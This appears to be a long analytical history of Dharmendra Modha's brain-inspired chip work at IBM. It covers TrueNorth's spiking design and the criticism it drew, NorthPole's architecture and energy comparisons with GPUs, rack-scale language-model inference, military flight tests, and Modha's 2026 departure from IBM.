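Modha said in Scientific American's *A Chip that Thinks Like a Brain*, in December 2011, that he was not trying to create a brain, although the vocabulary of neurons, synapses and worms invited people to think IBM was building one. He described the project as a "universal substrate" for many applications and an alternative to the usual computer architecture. In the 2014 post he wrote that "we have not built the brain, or any brain here", only a computer inspired by one.

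An engineer who starts from the brain might want to simulate it, extract its algorithms, or borrow its organisation. Modha made clear that he was not attempting a faithful simulation. In a post about the Sequoia run, also titled *10¹⁴*, Modha (2012) explained that the team had abstracted its neurons and synapses away from biology to get the most useful function for the least power, area and delay. These would be the wrong goals for a neuroscientist, who would judge a model by its resemblance to the brain.

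Modha's aim of finding the brain's algorithms seems to have faded, though he never renounced it in these statements. The 2011 paper that set out this aim came out in the same month as the first chips. By 2014, he expected to run existing neural-network algorithms on TrueNorth and to invent new ones, and he did not report finding any in the brain. Borrowing the brain's organisation was the one ambition he claimed outright, and the chip supports that claim.

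Modha's phrase "brain-in-a-box" fits badly with all this. In the abstract of an October conference talk, *Brain-Inspired Computing* (Modha, 2015), he promised to describe efforts to build one, "literally". The phrase is missing from his otherwise nearly identical abstract for a talk that February, but it appears in *SyNAPSE and Cortical Processor* (Esser), where his IBM colleague Steve Esser adds that the Department of Energy would be a partner.

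The phrase most likely referred to a long-standing hardware target. In 2011 Modha told Popular Science that IBM wanted to fit 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses into a shoebox and run them on about a kilowatt. In August 2015 he told Quartz that a "brain in a shoebox" might be possible within a decade, but that a computer with the intricacy and power of a human brain was probably still decades away. He evidently didn't think the box would contain a brain in the ordinary sense. But "literally" was the wrong word for a synapse count, and someone who read only the abstract could not have known what he meant.

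Even as a hardware target, the shoebox was far off. Modha's planned "1%-human-scale" rack would have run one trillion synapses on 4 kilowatts. The shoebox would have had to run 100 times as many synapses on a quarter of the power, making it 400 times as efficient. The largest system the team had built by 2019 held 64 chips, one sixty-fourth as many as the planned rack.

### Why the new machines would not replace the old

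Modha consistently said that ordinary computers would remain in use. In *The Quest to Build a Silicon Brain* (2013), he told Piore that people would still want to store their salaries and Social Security numbers on conventional machines. His chips would handle noisy data from the world, such as a face in a crowd, and pass a symbol, such as the person's name, to a conventional computer. "Neither can replace the other," he told *Scientific American*, because brainlike networks are as inefficient at fast addition as ordinary computers are at imitating brains.

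A TrueNorth neuron can send at most one spike per tick, so if it represents a number by how many spikes it sends, sending the number 1,000 takes a full second at the normal rate. Faster codes exist, but they all use many neurons to do what an ordinary processor does in a single step. Recognising a face depends much less on the exact value of any one signal, and thousands of slow, imprecise units can do it together.

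In 2014 Modha likened ordinary computers to the "left brain", fast and good with symbols and numbers, and TrueNorth to the "right brain", slow and good with patterns from the senses. The comparison oversimplifies the two hemispheres, which share most tasks, but it describes his division of labour reasonably well. It also implied that pattern recognition would suit the new machines better than the old ones, which was already in doubt by then. In 2012 a neural network running on GPUs had cut the error rate in a leading image-recognition contest from 25% to 16%, and GPUs were quickly becoming the standard hardware for such work.

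### LeCun's objection

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers behind modern neural networks, objected to Modha's approach before TrueNorth appeared. He told Piore that such hardware was useless without a learning algorithm to set the strengths of the synapses, and compared building it without one to building a car engine before working out how to harness an explosion.

When IBM announced TrueNorth, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, emailed journalists a critique, which Markoff (2014) reported in *A New Computer Chip Functions Like a Brain, IBM Says* for *The New York Times*. LeCun thought the chip "very limited in many ways" and doubted that the approach would ever outpace the fastest commercial processors. He also said the team's demonstration, in which the chip detected moving pedestrians and cars, would impress nobody in computer vision. He accepted that specialised chips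 for neural networks could be useful, but objected to IBM's design.

Sejnowski replied to LeCun that TrueNorth was like the first transistor. He said that it would need many generations before it could compete, but that it would then fit into phones, as GPUs never could.

LeCun gave his reasons at more length in a 2019 conference paper, *Deep Learning Hardware*. He wrote that spiking circuits seemed considerably worse than conventional digital ones at running realistic convolutional networks, the kind usually used for images. He added that no learning algorithm for spiking neurons had come close to the accuracy of backpropagation with continuous numbers, the standard training method.

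LeCun's scepticism came partly from experience. At Bell Labs, around 1990, his group built neural-network chips whose weights could only be −1, 0 or 1. Two of the group's later chips came close to commercial use reading envelopes and cheques, but software on ordinary signal processors displaced them. LeCun concluded that exotic designs are hard to bring to market and that the performance of the whole system matters more than raw speed. He did agree with part of TrueNorth's approach, and thought that hardware might eventually save power by working only when a unit becomes active, as the brain does.

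### Training deep networks for TrueNorth

From 2015 the team answered the complaint about algorithms by adapting backpropagation to the chip. This was difficult because backpropagation relies on the effects of small changes in the weights. A TrueNorth neuron either fires or doesn't, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect and occasionally flips the output.

Esser and colleagues worked around this with two approximations, which they used only during training. The first was for the slope of a neuron's output. A neuron fires when its summed input, r, is at least 0, so the true slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is infinite. The team used max(0, 1 − |r|) as the slope instead. A neuron at r = 0.2, close to the threshold, gets a slope of 0.8 and learns quickly, while one at r = 3 gets a slope of 0.

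The second approximation concerns the weights, which in these networks could only be −1, 0 or 1. During training, the computer kept a precise hidden value for each weight and adjusted that value in small steps. The weight changed from 0 to 1 when the hidden value reached 0.6, and changed back only when the hidden value fell to 0.4. This gap stopped weights from switching repeatedly between two values. After training, the team discarded the hidden values and loaded the weights onto the chip.

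Other researchers first trained a conventional network and then rounded it to fit TrueNorth, which reduces accuracy. *A New Learning Method for Inference Accuracy, Core Occupation, and Performance Co-optimization* (2016) describes the usual fix, which is to average over many spikes and many copies of the network. This takes extra time and cores. Esser and colleagues trained within the chip's limits from the start, which let them classify one image per tick.

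They tested eight sets of images and sounds, six of which appear below. The energy figures follow from their measurements of power and speed.

| Task | Best earlier accuracy | One TrueNorth chip | Best TrueNorth network | Energy per item, one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10 categories (CIFAR-10) | 91.7% | 83.4% | 89.3% | 0.16 millijoules |
| Photographs, 100 categories (CIFAR-100) | 65.4% | 55.6% | 65.5% | 0.14 millijoules |
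| House numbers | 98.1% | 96.7% | 97.5% | 0.10 millijoules |
| German traffic signs | 99.5% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 0.12 millijoules |
| Detecting speech in noise | 95.0% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 0.02 millijoules |
| Identifying speech sounds | 72.1% | 71.2% | 73.5% | 0.08 millijoules |

These are good results for such simple neurons and weights. They meet Hinton's objection, because the chip now had a working learning algorithm, but they meet LeCun's less fully. On the ten-category photographs, a single chip made twice as many errors as the best earlier network. Most of the more accurate networks needed several chips, up to the equivalent of eight, and the team only simulated these multi-chip networks. The comparison also left out networks trained on artificially varied copies of the images, a technique that can raise scores. The photographs were only 32 by 32 pixels.

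The energy figures cover only the chip, not the camera, communication with the chip, or the first layer of the network, which turns an ordinary image into spikes. The team did not measure a GPU on the same tasks, so the results don't show how much energy TrueNorth saved at equal accuracy. Later systems with several chips on a board were much less efficient. *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024) gives their efficiency as 360 to 1,420 images per joule, compared with more than 6,000 for a single chip.

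How the team used the neurons also supports part of LeCun's criticism. In these networks every neuron starts each image at zero and carries nothing over from one tick to the next, so the timing of spikes conveys no information, and a spike is just a 1 in a network of ones and zeros. The chip did well by running ordinary deep learning at very low precision, and training took place on GPUs. Esser and colleagues saw this as evidence of flexibility, because they had specified TrueNorth in 2011, a year before convolutional networks took off, and had not designed it to run them.

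In 2019, Modha still called the chip brain-inspired in *IEEE Computer Cover Feature*, but now defined it as a "neural network inference engine". Its successor, NorthPole, kept the low-precision weights next to the arithmetic and dropped the spikes.

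## 2019 to 2026: NorthPole and design guided by mathematics

NorthPole represents each unit's activity with an ordinary number instead of spikes. Modha and his colleagues presented the chip in *Neural inference at the frontier of energy, space, and time*, published in *Science* in October 2023. The project had nearly run out of money. According to DefenseScoop's *What IBM's new AI-enabling, brain-inspired computer chips could mean for DOD* (2023), a previous administration had cancelled its Pentagon funding. Maynard Holliday, the official in charge of critical technologies, agreed in 2021 to fund the rest of the project.

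### How a network runs inside the chip

NorthPole has 22 billion transistors, and the manufacturer GlobalFoundries made it with a 12-nanometre process. Smaller numbers denote newer processes, which generally give smaller and more efficient transistors. The chip is a grid of 256 cores, each with its own arithmetic circuits and 768 kilobytes of memory, for a total of 192 megabytes. A further 32 megabytes hold inputs and outputs. A network runs as follows:

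1. An ordinary computer loads the weights into the cores' memories, along with a schedule of every operation.
2. The computer writes an input, such as a photograph, to the chip.
3. For each layer of the network, one set of wires brings the cores their instructions and another brings them the weights they need.
4. Each core does its share of the multiplications and additions, and neighbouring cores exchange partial results over a third set of wires.
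5. A fourth set spreads the layer's results across the cores, where they become the inputs to the next layer.
6. After the last layer, the computer reads the output.

Only the input and output move on or off the chip. ResNet-50, a network that engineers often use to compare AI chips, has about 25 million weights. At one byte each, they fill about an eighth of the cores' memory.

NorthPole still moves weights, but only over short distances. A biological synapse stores its own strength, and TrueNorth imitated this by giving every synapse a fixed place in the hardware. In the *Science* paper, Modha and his colleagues argue that copying the brain this closely wastes silicon, which is better suited to fewer, faster neurons. NorthPole therefore stores each weight once and sends it to whichever cores need it. In some cases this makes a core's memory effectively 256 times larger.

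The team calculated that NorthPole does 3,000 times as much computation as TrueNorth and holds networks 640 times as large, with only four times as many transistors. Fabrizio Ottati, a chip engineer who analysed the paper in Neural Loop's *NorthPole, IBM's Latest Neuromorphic AI Hardware*, thought the comparison was not really fair because the two chips had completely different goals.

### The ten axioms

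The team organised the design around ten principles it called axioms. In the conference talk *Neural Inference at the Frontier of Energy, Space, and Time*, Akopyan (2024), who led the chip design team, labels four of them brain-inspired and one silicon-optimised.

| | Axiom | What it means | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Specialise in inference | The chip cannot train networks or run scientific programs | |
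| 2 | Low precision | Most numbers have 8, 4 or 2 bits | Brain |
| 3 | Many parallel cores | Each core does 2,048 operations per clock tick at 8 bits | Brain |
| 4 | Memory near computation | Each core has its own memory | Brain |
| 5 | Short and long connections | Some wires link neighbouring cores, others link all of them | Brain |
| 6 | Reconfigurable cores | Other wires deliver weights and instructions | Silicon |
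| 7 | Control without stalls | The schedule fixes every step in advance | |
| 8 | Training suited to the chip | Networks learn to tolerate low precision | |
| 9 | Software designed with the chip | A program works out the schedule | |
| 10 | Simple use | Write an input, run the network, read the output | |

Some of these ten axioms depend on one another, although nobody could deduce NorthPole from them the way a theorem is deduced from axioms in mathematics. For example, a trained network of this kind performs the same operations on every input, so a chip that only does inference (axiom 1) can follow a fixed schedule (axiom 7). Software can then arrange for each number to reach its core before the core needs it (axiom 9).

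The four labels show where the team says it got its ideas, but other engineers reached several of the same ideas without drawing on the brain. Ottati pointed out that people had been running networks with 8-bit numbers since about 2017 without claiming biological inspiration, and that a research chip called Eyeriss had spread memory among its arithmetic units in 2016. He doubted that naming sets of wires after the brain's grey and white matter made them brain-inspired. But he thought this didn't matter because the engineering was excellent, and he found the team's use of the brain more productive than the spiking-chip approach had been.

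Dropping spikes also meant giving up TrueNorth's way of saving energy. A TrueNorth synapse operated only when a spike arrived, whereas NorthPole runs the same schedule even if many of the numbers are zero, which wastes some multiplications. But as Ottati explained, reading a number from memory uses more energy than multiplying by it, so a chip that first reads every number to check for zeros loses most of the saving. NorthPole also has a much faster clock, running at 400 million ticks a second compared with TrueNorth's usual thousand. With these changes, Modha's team moved towards LeCun's position that conventional digital circuits run realistic networks better than spiking ones.

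### Recognising images

The *Science* paper compares NorthPole with Nvidia's V100, a GPU made by a similar 12-nanometre process and with a similar number of transistors. On ResNet-50, NorthPole classified 25 times as many images per joule and five times as many per second per transistor, with 22 times lower latency. Ottati's analysis gives figures for newer GPUs.

| Chip | Process | Power | Images per second | Images per joule |
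|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 7 nm | 400 W | 30,814 | about 80 |
| Nvidia H100 | 4 nm | 700 W | 81,292 | 116 |
| NorthPole | 12 nm | 74 W | 42,460 | 571 |

The H100 was nearly twice as fast as NorthPole, but NorthPole was five times as energy-efficient. The efficiency gap may be slightly smaller in practice, because 400 and 700 watts are the GPUs' maximum power ratings and the team took its GPU results from published sources instead of measuring them.

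A GPU can also train networks and run many other programs, and this flexibility uses extra energy. For a closer match, Ottati chose an experimental inference chip that Nvidia published in 2022. It classified only 212 images a second but 4,714 per joule, eight times NorthPole's figure. This comparison is also uneven, because the Nvidia chip was a small test chip that used a newer 5-nanometre process and 4-bit numbers. Still, it shows that a company best known for GPUs could build a very efficient inference chip without citing the brain as inspiration.

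### A rack for language models

Language models are too large for one NorthPole chip, so the team split them across many cards with one chip each. *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (Modha, 2024) describes a model with 3 billion weights that occupies 16 cards, with one layer on each of 14 cards and the output layer split across the other two. Each token passes through the cards in sequence, so different cards can work on different users' tokens at the same time. Only a small set of intermediate results has to travel between cards.

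DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, describe a rack with 288 cards in 18 servers. It can run 18 copies of the 3-billion-weight model, each serving 28 users, and every user receives a token about once a millisecond. The rack draws about 30 kilowatts, which gives:

- Users: 18 × 28 = 504.
- Tokens per second: 504 × 1,000 = 504,000.
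- Tokens per joule: 504,000 ÷ 30,000 = 16.8, or about 0.06 joules per token.

The speed is well supported, because the team measured 28,356 tokens a second on a single server, and 18 servers at that rate would produce about 510,000. The evidence for the power figure is less direct. The team measured 10 kilowatts on 84 cards running a different model, with 8 billion weights, and multiplied by three. The estimate is still plausible for the smaller model. Its cards drew 672 watts per server, an idle server drew 615, and the team allowed 350 per server for fans, which adds up to about 29 kilowatts for the rack's 18 servers.

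Each copy of the 8-billion-weight model takes six servers and produces 10,341 tokens a second, or about one token per joule. It has 2.7 times as many weights as the smaller model but uses 16 times as much energy per token, partly because it stores its activity and key-value cache in 8-bit numbers, while the smaller model mostly uses 4-bit numbers.

Modha's main comparisons with GPUs use the 3-billion-weight model. NorthPole produced 72.7 times as many tokens per joule as the H100 did when set to its shortest delay. Its delay was 46.9 times shorter than that of the L4, a 5-nanometre Nvidia GPU, set to its best energy efficiency. A GPU fetches weights from off-chip memory, and it can share each fetch among fewer users when it must answer quickly. NorthPole keeps its weights on the chip, so it can work efficiently on one user's token at a time.

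Modha summarises the L4 result as 50 times lower latency "at the same energy efficiency". If so, a company that processes documents overnight would save little electricity by switching from an L4 to NorthPole, while one that needs immediate replies could save a lot. Modha cares about latency partly because buying more machines lets a company handle more users but doesn't make each answer arrive sooner.

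### What the small memory rules out

Keeping everything on the chip limits the size of the model. At 4 bits each, 3 billion weights take 1.5 gigabytes, about half the core memory of 16 cards. Much of the rest goes to the key-value caches, which grow with the length of each user's text. With the 8-billion-weight model, DeBole and colleagues could serve 28 users with 2,048 tokens each or 14 users with 4,096. Both come to about 57,000 tokens, so at that rate a single text of that length would fill the cache space of six servers. The text in the Llama 3 example given earlier was more than twice as long, at 128,000 tokens.

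An OpenAI model with 120 billion weights would need 440 cards in two racks. A model with a trillion weights would take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, so just storing it would require about 2,600 chips, or nine racks. DeBole and colleagues argue that many businesses don't need such models, because small ones trained for a particular job can do as well at much lower cost. That is plausible for sorting invoices or answering routine questions, but less so for work that depends on the strongest models.

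Preparing the 8-billion-weight model for NorthPole also required GPUs, which the chip competes with. The team spent up to two weeks retraining the model on eight H100s so that it could tolerate lower precision. Across 19 tests, the retrained model averaged 56.8 on NorthPole, slightly better than the original's 56.4.

### "Architecture trumps Moore's Law"

When NorthPole appeared, Modha still described it mainly in terms of the brain. He told DefenseScoop that his team had built the brain's architecture (how it computes, stores and communicates) in ordinary silicon, without the brain's chemistry. He called the chip a "faint reflection of the brain". Two years later, he said in an article in the journal PNAS, which he excerpted on his blog in November 2025, that the team was driven "not so much by neuroscience" as by the architecture's "intrinsic mathematical potential".

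The two statements can both be true, since ideas from the brain could have started a design that mathematics then shaped. The change of emphasis is still large for someone who had set out to find the brain's core algorithms, and it was deliberate. In May 2025 Modha discussed the chip's history on the podcast Brains and Machines. The episode, *IBM Used Mathematics as Compass on Journey to NorthPole* (2025), presents the axioms as his approach to design. The Computer History Museum also published an oral history with him that year. Modha's *Computer History Museum Interview* (2025) connects it with the museum's acceptance of NorthPole into its collection.

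Modha probably uses "mathematical potential" to mean something like the fixed schedule. An engineer who knows every operation in advance can calculate, with little help from neuroscience, how much memory, arithmetic and communication each layer needs, and then look for the arrangement that wastes the least.

In the same article Modha said that "Architecture trumps Moore's Law", meaning that a better design can save more energy than smaller transistors. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. NorthPole's fivefold advantage over the H100, despite its much older process, is good evidence for his claim on image recognition. Some of that advantage comes from the architectural choice to give up training and general-purpose computing, which limits what the chip can do. Designers can also combine better architecture with smaller transistors,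 although "trumps" suggests they must choose. Nvidia's test chip did both, and in 2023 Modha's own team was exploring smaller designs.

### AI's progress on other chips

Meanwhile, AI advanced quickly on GPUs and other accelerators that keep most of a model's weights in off-chip memory. By late 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The von Neumann bottleneck evidently didn't prevent this progress, and NorthPole couldn't have replaced the chips that trained those models. Modha said in 2017 that the old architecture would not give machine intelligence the parallelism it needs. That looks wrong if it covers GPUs, which are von Neumann machines in the relevant sense because they fetch weights from a separate memory.

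His concern about power has held up much better. In 2025 DeBole and colleagues cited forecasts that single AI data centres would need a gigawatt or more, and companies have been building on that scale. One gigawatt would power about 33,000 NorthPole racks. These totals don't measure how much of the electricity goes into moving data, but other researchers also see data movement as a central problem. Roy, a researcher at Purdue, says AI needs hardware that integrates memory and computation more closely, "much like the human brain" (Purdue University, 2026).

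NorthPole has had little effect on AI's power use because it remains a research prototype. Modha counts more than 100 users. Holliday had hoped the chip would go into volume production after one or two more versions, but a different chip, Spyre, became the first production accelerator from IBM's research on AI chips, according to IBM Research's *Rapidly unlocking geospatial insights with IBM AI chips*.

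### Tests in the air

The Pentagon wanted NorthPole for places without a reliable connection to a data centre. Holliday mentioned drones, underwater vehicles and soldiers on foot, and recognising a weapon by its sound. Ottati doubted that a chip drawing 74 watts suited small devices, but power depends on the workload. Akopyan showed the chip detecting objects from two cameras in real time on less than 5 watts, not counting the rest of the board. In 2024 the team also built a rugged version for use outside data centres, which processed 611 ResNet-50 images per joule.

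In June 2026 Modha (2026) publicised a flight test of NorthPole by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works for the American military. The laboratory's *NorthPole AI Processor Flight Testing* reports that researchers connected the chip to the sensors of an aircraft flying over a base on Cape Cod, and that it accurately detected test vehicles on the ground as the data came in. The laboratory says the chip used "significantly less power" than other commercial AI processors, but gives no figures. The test is evidence that NorthPole works outside IBM, on the kind of job Modha had long had in mind.

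A second test he publicised provides less information about NorthPole. In July he posted a link with the same heading as a Lockheed Martin press release dated 4 August, *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The release describes an AI agent that flew an experimental fighter, the X-62. Using data from an infrared sensor, the agent steered towards a live target aircraft and completed 27 intercepts in eight flights.

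The release mentions neither IBM nor NorthPole. In *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, Kohler dates the infrared programme to April and describes another that ran at the same time. According to a U.S. Air Force caption, which does not name the chip, the other programme included "further chip integration for advanced sensor exploitation". Modha presumably saw a connection, since he filed his post under "Brain-inspired Computing" and "Collaborations". The intercepts are not evidence of how well NorthPole works without an account of what it did on the aircraft, if it was there at all.

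### Leaving IBM

Modha left IBM in July 2026. On 16 July, exactly 22 years after he founded the project, he published a post looking back on it. He thanked IBM, his team and the military, and wrote that the project had uncovered "new principles of computer architecture beyond von Neumann". He gave no reason for leaving. In September he linked to a statement of his new company's values.

Modha's October essay on errors in decisions may help explain his move. In it, he recommends acting when the chance of being right exceeds the harm of acting wrongly divided by the combined harm of acting wrongly and wrongly holding back. If acting wrongly does nine times as much harm as wrongly holding back, the threshold is 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 90%. If the ratio is reversed, it is 10%. Modha wrote that large organisations resemble the first case and startups the second, and that large organisations are often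 too cautious even about decisions they could reverse. He didn't mention IBM, so it is only a guess that he had his own move in mind.

No dated statement by Modha on the risks or control of intelligent machines has come to light.
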